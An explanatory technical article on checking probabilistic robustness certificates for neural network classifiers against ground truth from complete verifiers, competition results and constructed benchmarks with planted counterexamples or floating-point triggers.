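# Testing probabilistic robustness certificates for neural networks against ground truth

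## Robustness, verifiers and what a probabilistic certificate claims

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image or a set of sensor readings, scores each of several classes, and outputs the highest-scoring one. Small changes to the input, even ones a person would not notice, can change that output. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. Neural network verification tries to prove, for a given network and input, that no change within stated limits can produce one. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that the exact problem is NP-complete and that the known exact methods take time that grows exponentially with network size in the worst case. Other methods draw random samples or fit a probability model and, instead of a proof, issue a probabilistic certificate, which is a claim of robustness that may be wrong with a small stated probability.

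Whether the stated probability is correct is partly an empirical question, because code has bugs and the assumptions behind a theorem can fail on real networks. One check is to run the method on cases where the ground truth is independently known and look for certificates that contradict it. This requires care about exactly what a certificate claims, because people use "probabilistic robustness" for quite different claims.

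### The margin and its minimum

A test question, or instance, consists of a network, an input x₀ whose right class is c, a perturbation region C around x₀, and the property to check, here that the network answers c everywhere in C. The region is usually a box in which each coordinate may move by at most ε, the half-width. If s_j(x) is the score of class j at the point x, the margin is the score of the right class minus the best rival score:

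m(x) = s_c(x) − max_{j≠c} s_j(x)

The network is right at x when m(x) > 0. A point of C with m(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample (ties count as failures). Everything then hangs on one number, the minimum of the margin over the region:

m* = min_{x∈C} m(x)

The instance is robust if and only if m* > 0. Some authors use the opposite sign. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, subtract the correct class's score from the highest rival score, so a positive value in their paper means failure.

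A network with two inputs shows how this works. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use it as a running example, with a single output that plays the part of the margin. Call the inputs a and b. Two hidden units compute u = max(0, 2a + b) and v = max(0, −3a + 4b), and the output simplifies to

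m(a, b) = 2u + v − 2·max(0, 4u − 2v)

At the input (0, 1) the margin is 6, so the network classifies it correctly. For a box of half-width ε = 2 around this input, Marzari and colleagues computed an exact minimum margin of −33, so the instance is not robust. The minimum for smaller boxes can be calculated by hand. It is 1.7 at ε = 0.3, at the corner (0.3, 0.7), and −2.4 at ε = 0.4, at the corner (0.4, 0.6). The sign changes at ε = 14/41, about 0.341, which is the network's exact robustness radius at this input.

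### Verifiers and attacks

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a non-robust instance as robust. A sound verifier is complete if it also settles every instance, given enough time; most complete verifiers split the problem into cases until each case is easy. An incomplete verifier computes only a lower bound on m*. A positive bound proves that the instance is robust, but any other bound is inconclusive because it may be loose.

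Interval arithmetic, the crudest sound method, illustrates this on the toy network. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each unit, layer by layer, and ignores that u and v depend on the same two inputs.

| Half-width ε | Exact minimum margin | Interval lower bound | True answer | Interval method returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 4.7 | robust | robust |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | −5.5 | robust | unknown |
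| 0.4 | −2.4 | −11.6 | not robust | unknown |
| 2 | −33 | −56 | not robust | unknown |

The method is right whenever it commits itself, and it commits itself only once in four rows.

An attack searches for a counterexample, usually by following the gradient of the margin downhill. A counterexample disproves robustness, but the attack can miss one that exists. In the toy network at ε = 0.4, small downhill steps from (0, 1) lead to (−0.3, 0.6), where the margin is 3.3 and increases in every direction inside the box. The counterexample is at the opposite corner, across a ridge in the margin. An attack that starts from a random point in the box has a one in seven chance of starting on the counterexample's side of the ridge. Nobody knows the corresponding odds for an image classifier with thousands of inputs.

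The three possible outcomes are therefore robust, not robust and unknown. The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) writes them as "unsat", "sat" and "unknown". The competition's specifications describe a counterexample, so "unsat" means that no point satisfies the description. A complete verifier that runs out of time also returns "unknown". If no complete verifier has proved robustness and nobody has found a counterexample, the instance is unsettled.

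Papers define completeness differently. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call a verifier complete if it never rejects a safe network. This definition does not require soundness, so a program that called every instance robust would be complete. A complete verifier can provide ground truth only if it is also sound.

### Three claims that share a name

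The oldest of the three is a claim about the violation rate. Choose a probability distribution D over the region, often the uniform one. The claim is that the network fails with probability at most κ:

Pr_{x∼D}[m(x) ≤ 0] ≤ κ

Webb and colleagues proposed this probability as a measure of robustness in its own right. They argued that a large network, such as one that detects objects in front of a car, will almost certainly have some counterexample, so the manufacturer can't learn from a verdict of "not robust" how serious the problem is. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses this definition and trains networks against it. The definition's weakness is that the result depends on the choice of D. In the toy instance at ε = 0.4, the failures fill a small triangle in one corner of the box, so under a uniform D the network fails with probability exactly 1/84, or about 1.2%. If D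 instead put all its weight equally on the four corners, the same network would fail a quarter of the time.

A stronger claim is that, with confidence 1 − α, the region contains no counterexample (m* > 0). This is the meaning of "robust" in a verifier's output, with an allowance for error. Sampling cannot support this claim without further assumptions, since the failures may occupy a part of the region too small for any practical sample to hit. The same paper by Marzari and colleagues contains both kinds of guarantee. One theorem, from classical statistics on tolerance limits, covers at least a stated fraction of the region. Another extends the guarantee to the whole region by adding a correction, based on extreme-value theory, for how far the true minimum may lie below the smallest sampled value. The two guarantees are worded almost alike, but Marzari and colleagues describe the one for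 a fraction as weaker.

The remaining claim concerns a smoothed version of the network, not the network itself. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise to the input of any network and define the smoothed network's answer as the class that the original network returns most often under that noise. They prove that this majority answer cannot change within a Euclidean radius R, which grows with the size of the majority. Nobody can compute the majority exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it from random draws, and the resulting claim is that the smoothed network is robust within R, with confidence 1 − α.

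Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) use the term differently in *Robustness of Neural Networks*. They call a network probabilistically robust if it is robust around most inputs, with the probability taken over the inputs it will receive in use. This claim is about a population of instances, so a test on a single instance cannot confirm or refute it.

The three claims need different ground truth:

| Claim | What it covers | What refutes it | What does not refute it |
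|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate at most κ | The share of the region on which the original network fails, under a stated distribution | An exact violation rate above κ | One counterexample, or a complete verifier's "not robust" |
| No counterexample exists | Every point of the region, original network | One valid counterexample, from any source, or a complete verifier's "not robust" | "Unknown", however many verifiers return it |
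| Smoothed network robust within R | The majority answer under noise at every point within R | A point within R at which the majority answer is a different class | A counterexample to the original network |

In the toy instance at ε = 0.4, the counterexample (0.4, 0.6) refutes any certificate that no counterexample exists. It does not refute a certificate that the uniform violation rate is at most 5%, which is true. A certificate that the rate is at most 1% is false, but the counterexample alone does not show this. To show it, we also need the actual rate, which is 1/84, or about 1.2%.

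A counterexample to the original network is not direct evidence about the smoothed network. Suppose the original network errs only in a small pocket of the input space, and noise centred on a counterexample lands in that pocket one time in ten. The smoothed network then classifies the counterexample correctly, because the original network is right on nine out of ten noisy copies. The smoothed network can also be wrong where the original is right. The two coincide only in special cases. For example, Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a linear two-class classifier leaves it unchanged, so a counterexample to one is a counterexample to the other.

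If a complete verifier proves the instance robust, no counterexample exists and the violation rate is zero under every distribution on the region. The proof does not establish whether the smoothed network is robust, because Gaussian noise reaches beyond any box.

### What the confidence level refers to

For a certifier that uses random sampling, α limits the chance that the random draws lead to a false certificate on one fixed instance. Under Li and colleagues' definition of probabilistic verification, the procedure must decline to certify with probability at least 1 − α on every instance that has a counterexample, and its randomness must be independent of the input.

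The toy instance allows an exact calculation. The simplest certifier for the violation rate draws n uniform points and certifies "at most κ" if the network is right on all of them. If the true rate exceeds κ, the chance of n clean draws is below (1 − κ)ⁿ, so the certifier keeps its promise when

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − κ)

For κ = 1% and α = 1% this gives 459 draws. The true rate is 1/84, slightly above 1%, so a certificate would be false. The chance that all 459 draws miss the bad corner is (83/84)⁴⁵⁹, about 0.4%. Over many runs with fresh random numbers, the certifier would issue a false certificate about four times per thousand, fewer than the ten that α = 1% allows.

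With κ = 5%, the formula requires only 90 draws, and all of them miss the corner in about 34% of runs. The resulting certificates are true, since 1.2% is less than 5%. But a reader who takes "99% confidence" to mean that the region is free of counterexamples will be wrong about this instance in those runs. The procedure is correct, but its result is easy to misread because it involves two small probabilities. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that the usual statement has become a probability about a probability, with a tolerance κ and a significance level α that both need justifying. They propose a single measure instead.

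The confidence level is also not the share of certificates that are true. If a certifier for the absence of counterexamples errs with probability exactly 1% on each of 1,000 non-robust instances, it issues about ten certificates, all of them false. On 1,000 robust instances, every certificate the same certifier issues is true. It satisfies a 99% confidence level in both cases, and a certifier that always declined would satisfy any confidence level. The fraction of certificates that are false depends on how many non-robust instances the test contains and how often the certifier issues certificates for the robust ones, and α determines neither.

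Even a small α allows some false certificates over a large test set. Cohen and colleagues certified all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with α = 0.001, so the guarantee allows an average of up to ten false certificates per pass. They therefore call their main figure "approximate" certified accuracy, though they find that correcting for this makes a negligible difference when α is small.

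All of this assumes that the statistical reasoning is sound. That assumption is hard to fault when a certificate uses independent uniform draws and a simple count of failures. When a certificate relies on a probability model, its stated confidence is guaranteed only if the model is correct. For example, the extreme-value correction of Marzari and colleagues requires the sampled margins to follow a particular limiting distribution near their minimum. If a network's margins do not, a stated confidence of 99% is not guaranteed, and only comparison with the ground truth can show how far off it is.

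### Why false certificates go unnoticed

People use probabilistic methods when exact ones fail. Marzari and colleagues recommend theirs for competition instances that the best formal verifiers cannot solve. The verification toolbox NNV3 (Tumlin, Sasaki et al., 2026) switches to sampling for networks "beyond the practical reach of exact methods". The resulting coverage guarantee is a claim about a share of the region, so an "unsat" result based on it is weaker than one from a sound verifier.

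There are many such instances. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. A leading complete verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 instances and still timed out on 2,994, about 5%.

On an unsettled instance, only a counterexample can show that a certificate is false, and the instance is unsettled partly because nobody has found one. Ladner and colleagues state that the ground truth is generally not known in advance. Under the competition's rules, when tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample, and otherwise the "unsat" stands. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns 10, but a tool is penalized for a wrong "unsat" only if a competitor finds a counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, searches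 for the extremes of the network's output by sampling and optimization. Its author describes its "unsat" answers as "high-confidence but unsound" and gives no number for the confidence.

The choice of benchmark can also hide errors. For a set of vision-transformer instances in the previous year's contest, the proposers removed every image on which a strong attack with 1,000 restarts had found a counterexample, and every image that a simple verifier could prove robust. The remaining images were hard, as intended, but had almost no known counterexamples, so a tool that answered "unsat" to everything might do very well on them. The proposers warn in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers.

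Marzari and colleagues object to comparing probabilistic methods with provable ones, arguing that the two differ in kind. The objection has some force for claims about violation rates, since a "not robust" verdict does not contradict them. It has little force for a certificate that no counterexample exists, because that claim is true or false of the instance whatever method produced it, and a complete verifier answers the same question. The harder problem is that the instances a complete verifier can settle tend to be smaller or easier than those for which anyone would want a probabilistic certificate, so finding no errors on the settled instances is only indirect evidence about the rest.

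## Getting ground truth from complete verifiers

Most networks that complete verifiers can handle consist of weighted sums and rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs max(0, t) for an input t, so it is always in one of two states, either passing t on unchanged or outputting zero. If we fix the state of every ReLU, the network becomes a linear function, whose minimum over a box is easy to calculate. But the number of combinations of states doubles with every ReLU that can change state inside the box. Complete verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid trying them all.

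### Encoding the network as a mixed-integer program

One approach gives the whole problem to a general-purpose optimizer. A mixed-integer linear program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, express a ReLU in this form. Suppose that its input t stays between L and U everywhere in the region, with L < 0 < U. Let y be the output and d a switch that can only be 0 or 1. Four constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly:

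y ≥ 0,  y ≥ t,  y ≤ U·d,  y ≤ t − L·(1 − d)

If d = 1, the constraints y ≥ t and y ≤ t force y = t. If d = 0, the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0 force y = 0, which y ≥ t allows only where t ≤ 0. The verifier adds the limits of the box and the condition that the margin is at most zero. Any solution contains a counterexample. If the optimizer proves that no solution exists, the instance is robust.

The amount of computation depends on L and U, because a ReLU whose input never changes sign inside the box needs no switch. The toy network has three ReLUs, u, v and w = max(0, 4u − 2v), and its margin is 2u + v − 2w. At ε = 0.4, the input of u ranges from −0.2 to 2.2 and the input of v from 1.2 to 6.8. Only u and w need switches, which leaves four of the eight combinations. At ε = 0.3, the input of u is also positive throughout the box, so only w needs a switch.

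Tjeng and colleagues therefore compute rough limits by interval arithmetic and use slower linear programming only where those limits leave the sign undetermined. On a digit classifier with ε = 0.1, their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image, compared with 7.8 seconds when they used linear programming throughout. When they computed the limits for all valid images instead of for the box, it took 58 seconds, and the average search grew from about 2 nodes to 650. For one classifier, they found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved all the others robust, so every image had a ground truth.

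### Bounding and splitting

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2026, relies mainly on its own branch-and-bound search. It first computes a lower bound on the margin by replacing each undecided ReLU with two straight lines, one above its graph and one below, so that the bound becomes a linear function of the inputs.

In the toy network at ε = 0.3, only w is undecided, and interval arithmetic places its input between −11.8 and 3.8. The straight-line bound puts the margin at −1.9 or more, which is tighter than the −5.5 from plain interval arithmetic but still inconclusive, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. When the input of w is negative, w = 0 and the margin simplifies to a + 6b, which is at least 3.9 in the box. When that input is positive, the margin simplifies to −27a + 14b, which is at least 1.7. Both bounds are above zero, so the instance is robust.

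At ε = 0.4 there are three cases. If u = 0, then w = 0 too and the margin is at least 1.2. If u is active and w is not, the margin is at least 3.2. If both are active, the lowest value is −2.4, at the corner (0.4, 0.6). The verifier must check that u and w are both active at this corner. They are, so the corner is a counterexample. If they were not, the verifier would have to tighten the bound or split again. The process always ends because the number of ReLUs is finite, but it could take longer than a human lifetime.

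Better limits can make a split unnecessary. The true range of w's input at ε = 0.3 is −9.4 to 1.4, and with these limits the straight-line bound is 1.7 without a split. Much of the engineering in α,β-CROWN is meant to produce better limits. The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which the program adjusts by gradient ascent. The β stands for multipliers that bring the conditions of each case into the bound. Every permitted choice of slopes and multipliers gives a valid bound, so a poor choice only loosens it. The program also uses the mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks.

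### Solving for the exact radius

The same encoding can find the exact radius. We let the box size s vary instead of fixing it at ε, and find the smallest s at which some rival class scores at least as high as the right one. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem once for each rival class and takes the smallest answer. In the toy network, the nearest failures are on the line 27a = 14b. A growing box around (0, 1) first touches this line at its corner (s, 1 − s), where 27s = 14(1 − s), so s = 14/41.

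The limits L and U must hold for every box size that the optimizer may try. A counterexample from an attack helps limit those sizes, because the exact radius can't be larger than the distance to it. Tjeng and colleagues note that a verifier with a fixed ε can also find the radius by binary search, repeatedly testing the size halfway between the largest known to be robust and the smallest known not to be. If time runs out, the result is an interval of unsettled sizes, with robust sizes below it and non-robust sizes above it.

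One radius gives the ground truth for every ε, so it is much more useful than a verdict at a single ε. The labels are least reliable near the radius. Troxell and colleagues set ε to 0.999 times the computed radius, so that every instance should be robust, and several leading verifiers answered "not robust". They attribute many of these false answers to numerical tolerances, but the optimizer that produced their labels has tolerances too. For a radius of 0.01, ε is only 0.00001 below the radius, and optimizers commonly accept constraint violations of 0.000001. Running the network on the supposed counterexample would show whether the verifier or the label is wrong.

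### Checking a counterexample and checking a proof

We can check a counterexample without trusting the tool that found it. We confirm that the point is inside the region, run the network on it once and look at the scores.

Even so, the VNN-COMP organizers have had to revise this check. In 2025 they found that the same counterexample could violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another, because the machines rounded differently. In 2026 they ran every submitted point in a fixed software environment, on the processor of the machine type the tool's developers had chosen. They recomputed the outputs instead of using those the tools reported.

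Ladner and colleagues also explain why the input of a counterexample must now satisfy the specification exactly. If the checker allows a tolerance, it can accept a counterexample to a robust instance. At ε = 0.3414 the toy instance is robust, with a minimum margin of 0.0026. But if the checker accepts points up to 0.0001 outside the box, (0.3415, 0.6585) passes as a counterexample, with a margin of −0.0015. One tool could then prove the instance robust while another refuted it, and the rules would accept both results.

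If the recomputed output for a submitted counterexample misses the violation by no more than 0.0001, the organizers class the answer as "correct with tolerance". It earns full points, but they do not use it to penalize tools that answered "robust". At ε = 0.341462, for example, the toy instance is robust by a margin of about 0.00006, yet a tool that submitted the corner as a counterexample would earn the same 10 points as a tool that proved robustness. This is reasonable for a competition, but anyone who takes labels from the results has to treat this class as unsettled.

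A proof of robustness has no comparable check, because the evidence for it is the whole search, including every case, every bound and the arithmetic behind them. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Until then, the usual substitute is a second verifier. This is weaker than it looks because several entrants share parts, and a fault in a shared part can make them agree on a wrong answer. The baseline tool SuperSimple uses the same bounding library as α,β-CROWN, and at least four tools can call the same commercial optimizer, Gurobi.

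### What the competition's scoring does and does not settle

VNN-COMP requires proof only from tools that claim a violation. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool gains on average by answering "robust" whenever the chance of being refuted is below one in sixteen.

The rules in the competition's 2025 report do not include a vote, and one valid counterexample outweighs any number of "robust" answers. Troxell and colleagues cite that report when they write that the competition settles disagreements over numerical tolerance by majority vote, and that an instance counts as robust if no tool finds a valid counterexample, even if tools time out. Their description fits an earlier edition. In 2021 tools did not have to supply counterexamples, and Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, settled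 disputes by vote or by ruling against the one tool that disagreed with the rest.

Their statement about unrefuted instances is partly right. An unrefuted "robust" answer earns points, but a time-out earns nothing, and where every tool times out the competition has no verdict. Earning points also doesn't show that a tool proved robustness. One 2026 benchmark had 21 instances built on image-generating networks. SobolBox, which samples and cannot prove robustness, earned points for nine "robust" answers there, and no other entrant earned points for more than eight. SobolBox also received two penalties on the same benchmark.

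Defaulting to "robust" can also penalize a tool that answered correctly. In one case, reported in a footnote to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), the tool Cgdtest answered "robust" and α,β-CROWN answered "not robust". The developers of α,β-CROWN supplied the counterexample only after the scoring, and their result for that benchmark still includes a penalty.

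### Penalties in 2025 and 2026

The reports count answers that the organizers marked as incorrect, not disagreements as such. Incorrect answers include claims of a violation without a valid counterexample. In 2025 the organizers scored everything twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that were off by up to a millionth.

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 0.000001 | 2026 |
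|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | not entered | not entered | 14 |
| ACT | not entered | not entered | 10 |
| Agate | not entered | not entered | 955 |

The two columns for 2025 differ by 433 answers, and the tables of Kaulen and colleagues show that all 433 were "robust" answers that the strict rule had counted as correct. SobolBox gave 382 of them, a third of all its "robust" answers, so the label depended on a discrepancy of a millionth for at least 382 instances. Most of these instances were probably not robust, since the six other tools together called at most 51 of them robust. If so, the strict rule counted as correct several hundred wrong answers from a tool that works by sampling. For anyone testing probabilistic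 certificates, the strict rule makes counterexamples harder to establish and therefore false certificates harder to detect.

In 2026, Agate gave the most incorrect answers, but its count is the least informative because, according to its developer, a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. The other twelve tools gave 180 incorrect answers against about 24,100 that the organizers accepted, a rate of roughly 0.7%. Five of them gave no incorrect answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one against 3,164 accepted answers. These rates are lower limits, since some false "robust" answers may not have been refuted.

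Even 0.7% is high compared with the α = 0.001 that some certifiers use. If the verifier that supplies the labels is wrong more often than α allows the certifier to be, many apparent false certificates may be errors in the ground truth. Each contradiction needs individual inspection before it is counted against the certifier.

### How exact answers go wrong

The mixed-integer encoding is exact on paper, but optimizers work with tolerances. Suppose that U = 1,000 and the optimizer treats d = 0.00001 as zero. The constraint y ≤ U·d then allows an output of 0.01 from a ReLU that should output zero. Such errors add behaviour that the network does not have, so they tend to produce false counterexamples, which can be exposed by running the network on them. Rounding can also remove behaviour that the network does have. The verifier then reports "robust", and there is no counterexample to check. Zombori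 and colleagues designed a network in 2021 to provoke such errors. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) tested it on a range of verifiers. The network fooled MIPVerify, the tool of Tjeng and colleagues, and two others that also use optimization, but not the verifiers that rely on bound propagation alone.

Bound propagation also introduces rounding errors. A program can account for them by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but few do. Of the twelve tools entered in the 2021 competition, Bak and colleagues listed only ERAN as fully sound in this sense, and only until it called a linear-programming solver. Rounding this way made ERAN up to 64 times slower than it was with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Programming errors can also produce wrong verdicts. Troxell and colleagues found one that made a popular verifier call non-robust instances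 robust, and its developers have since corrected it.

A verifier can also prove a property that holds in exact arithmetic but fails when the network runs on a computer. Floating-point arithmetic rounds after every step, so the result can depend on the precision and on the order of the additions. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit numbers and 1 in 64-bit numbers. Szász and colleagues used this to attack a digit classifier trained to withstand perturbations of 0.1. They inserted a small unit that computes a sum of this kind. The network classifies 98.11% of the test images correctly when the sum has one value, but when it has the other, a hidden mechanism changes the answers and accuracy falls to 0.11%.

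Szász and colleagues built two networks that respond to numerical precision and three that respond to the order of addition. They ran the three order-sensitive networks in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor and batches of one or ten images. One network misbehaved in five environments, another in one, and the third in none, although some orders of addition would trigger it. They then tested ten verifier configurations on the networks with the first 100 test images, and called a verifier sound only if it certified none of the images.

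| Hidden trigger | Environments in which the network misbehaved | Verifier configurations fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 of 2 (32-bit or 64-bit) | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy for verifiers | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The verifiers fail because they bound the sum in one order, and adding in another order can give a value outside those bounds. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds hold if the environment always adds in the same order and the verifier uses that order and the environment's precision. They suspect that finding the worst order is intractable in general.

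These networks were deliberately built to cause errors, so the results don't show how often errors occur in ordinary networks. The underlying mismatch still affects any test of a probabilistic certificate, because a certifier that draws samples runs the actual floating-point network, usually in large batches, while the verifier analyzes an ideal network with real-number arithmetic. When the minimum margin is close to zero, the two can disagree even if each is correct about the network it evaluates.

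In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) examine verifying the program code itself instead. They wrote 912 small C programs, from single activation functions to whole networks, each with a property they already knew to be true or false. They knew some of these answers by construction and found others by trying every possible 32-bit input. One program computes x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic an input of 15 gives 0.9375 and a slightly larger input gives 0.93749994. A correct proof that the exact function never decreases would therefore not hold for the code.

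Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on these programs. On average, the verifiers gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs, incorrect verdicts on 3%, and no verdict on the rest. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) cites this result as 3% of verification tools' verdicts being incorrect, but the 3% is a share of all programs. About a fifth of the verdicts given were incorrect. This is not an error rate for α,β-CROWN or any other neural network verifier, because the tools tested analyse C code.

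### A checklist for accepting an answer

For an answer of "not robust":

1. Obtain the counterexample itself. Without one, treat the instance as unsettled.
2. Check that every coordinate is inside the perturbation region, with no tolerance, using the numbers exactly as the network will receive them.
3. Run the network on the point with the precision, library, hardware and batch size that the certifier under test uses, and then in a second environment.
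4. If the margin is within 0.0001 of zero, or its sign differs between environments, set the instance aside as borderline.

For an answer of "robust":

1. Accept it only from a sound verifier that reports a finished proof.
2. Confirm it with a second verifier that shares neither the bounding library nor the optimizer, and run a strong attack as well.
3. Ask the verifier to prove a slightly larger box, for example 1% larger. If it finds a valid counterexample there, the instance is close to its exact radius and the label is fragile. If it runs out of time, the label has merely missed this extra support.
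4. Test the verifier on non-robust instances with known answers, such as those of SoundnessBench, a benchmark with hidden counterexamples.

Whichever answer the verifier returns, testers should confirm that the verifier and the certifier tested the same property. Tjeng and colleagues do not count a tie between two classes as a failure, but Troxell and colleagues do. Tjeng and colleagues also restrict the box to valid pixel values, so a certifier that samples the unrestricted box covers a larger region. Testers should also record the software versions, precision, tolerances and time limit with each label, so that others can repeat the check when a certificate contradicts it.

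## Building test instances whose answer is known in advance

A complete verifier can label only the instances it can solve, and some of its labels may be wrong. A tester can avoid both problems by constructing instances whose answers are known in advance, for example by planting a counterexample in a network during training, or by choosing the weights so that a short proof rules out any counterexample.

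The competition shows why such instances are useful. In 2023 it included vision-transformer instances on which no entrant found a counterexample, and the verifier Marabou reported all of them robust. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that those answers later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. Something similar may have happened in 2026, when the tool ACT answered "robust" on all 200 vision-transformer instances and took the top score on that benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. Ladner and colleagues list no penalties for ACT on that benchmark, but nobody submitted a valid counterexample, so ACT's answers on the other 77 may be right or wrong.

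### Planting counterexamples that attacks miss

Zhou and colleagues trained networks to make errors at points chosen beforehand. For an input x₀ with right class c and a box around it, they picked a random point x′ in the box and a wrong class t. They trained the network to answer t at x′ and c everywhere else in the box. These two aims conflict, so the training loss is the sum of two terms.

The first term creates the error. For each planted point it is

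max{0, s_c(x′) − s_t(x′) + λ}, with λ = 0.01

This reaches zero once class t scores 0.01 higher than class c at x′, so it does not push training to widen the gap further. (The paper's formula is ambiguous about where to evaluate s_c, but x′ is a counterexample only if the two scores are compared there.) An ordinary classification loss would keep widening the gap, which Zhou and colleagues found makes the point easier for attacks to find.

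The second term is adversarial training. In every pass through the data, an attack searches each box for the worst point it can find, and training corrects the network there. If training uses only the newest attack points, correcting one error tends to bring back earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore stored the attack points from the last 300 passes and averaged the loss over all of them.

Storing points from many passes and capping the gap were both necessary. In tests on one network design, storing the points from one or ten passes produced no hidden counterexamples. Storing the points from 300 passes produced an average of 5.8 to 10 for every ten planted, depending on the box and input size. Without the cap on the gap, the average was never above 1.2.

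After training, they attacked every box with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 gradient steps each, and with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. The networks misclassified all 260 planted points as intended, but they kept only the 206 planted instances on which every attack failed. The set covers 26 networks of nine designs, one of which has no hidden counterexample at one of its settings. It also includes 260 instances without a planted point, so that developers cannot assume that every answer is "not robust". The attacks found no counterexamples in those either, so their answers are unknown unless a verifier proves them robust.

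Random sampling is extremely unlikely to hit the planted points. Every coordinate of x′ is at least 98% of the way from the center of the box to its edge, so the point lies close to a corner. A uniform random point lands in that corner cell with probability 10⁻²⁰ for 10 inputs and 10⁻⁵⁰ for 25 inputs. The failing pocket may extend beyond the cell, but it is thin. On two networks, Zhou and colleagues measured the distance from each planted point to the nearest correctly classified point. It averaged 0.00026 in boxes of half-width 0.5 on one network and 0.00073 in boxes of half-width 0.2 on the other. A certificate that the uniform violation rate is at most 1% is therefore almost certainly true on these instances, while a certificate that no counterexample exists is false.

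### What the verifiers got wrong

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the planted instances, with 100 seconds for each. Converted from percentages to counts, the false "robust" answers were:

| Verifier | False "robust" answers | Planted instances it supports | Network type |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on activations | 10 | 206 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input box | 7 | 206 | Average pooling |
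| NeuralSAT, splitting on activations | 10 | 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the input box | 4 | 206 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 | Tanh, vision transformer |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 | None |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 | None |

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both compute bounds with the library auto_LiRPA, which treated every pooling layer as if its window moved by exactly the window's width. When a network did otherwise, the library silently returned wrong bounds. Checking one tool against the other would have shown them agreeing. The library's developers fixed the bug with the help of the planted instances. Marabou's 2023 version reported 19 of the 20 planted transformer instances as robust. Its developers suspect the interaction with Gurobi but have not found the specific cause.

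A verifier with a serious bug can also pass this test. Zhou and colleagues deliberately damaged α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the box and all the internal bounds by a chosen fraction. On four networks, no false "robust" answer appeared until the fraction reached at least 26%, and about 50% on one of them, although shrinking the box by 3% is enough to exclude the planted point. The damaged verifiers presumably ran out of time before reaching a conclusion. When the tools were instead made to drop random cases from the search, the test didn't reveal the bug until they dropped at least 38% of the cases. A certifier based on sampling usually finishes on time, so planted instances test it more directly than they test a slow verifier.

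Tools soon find counterexamples that were planted to be hard to find. The α,β-CROWN team proposed a new version of the hidden-counterexample benchmark for VNN-COMP 2026, with two networks and 60 instances. Vibecheck found valid counterexamples for 39 instances and α,β-CROWN for 45, and five tools each proved 14 instances robust. NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN one, but Ladner and colleagues do not state whether these were for false "robust" answers or invalid counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues recommend retraining the networks against each new, stronger attack. In a test of a probabilistic certifier, the planted counterexamples only need to escape that certifier's own search.

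### Answers taken from logic

Another 2026 benchmark, SAT ReLU, gets its known answers from logical formulas. Edoardo Manino generated 100 random formulas made of clauses such as "p or q or r". Half have an assignment of true and false that satisfies every clause, and half have none. Each formula becomes a network with one input per variable, between 0 and 1. A single ReLU can check a clause, since max(0, 1 − p − q − r) is 0 when at least one variable is 1, and 1 when all three are 0. Other units produce a positive output when any input is strictly between 0 and 1, and the specification excludes those points. A counterexample therefore exists if and only if the formula has a satisfying assignment.

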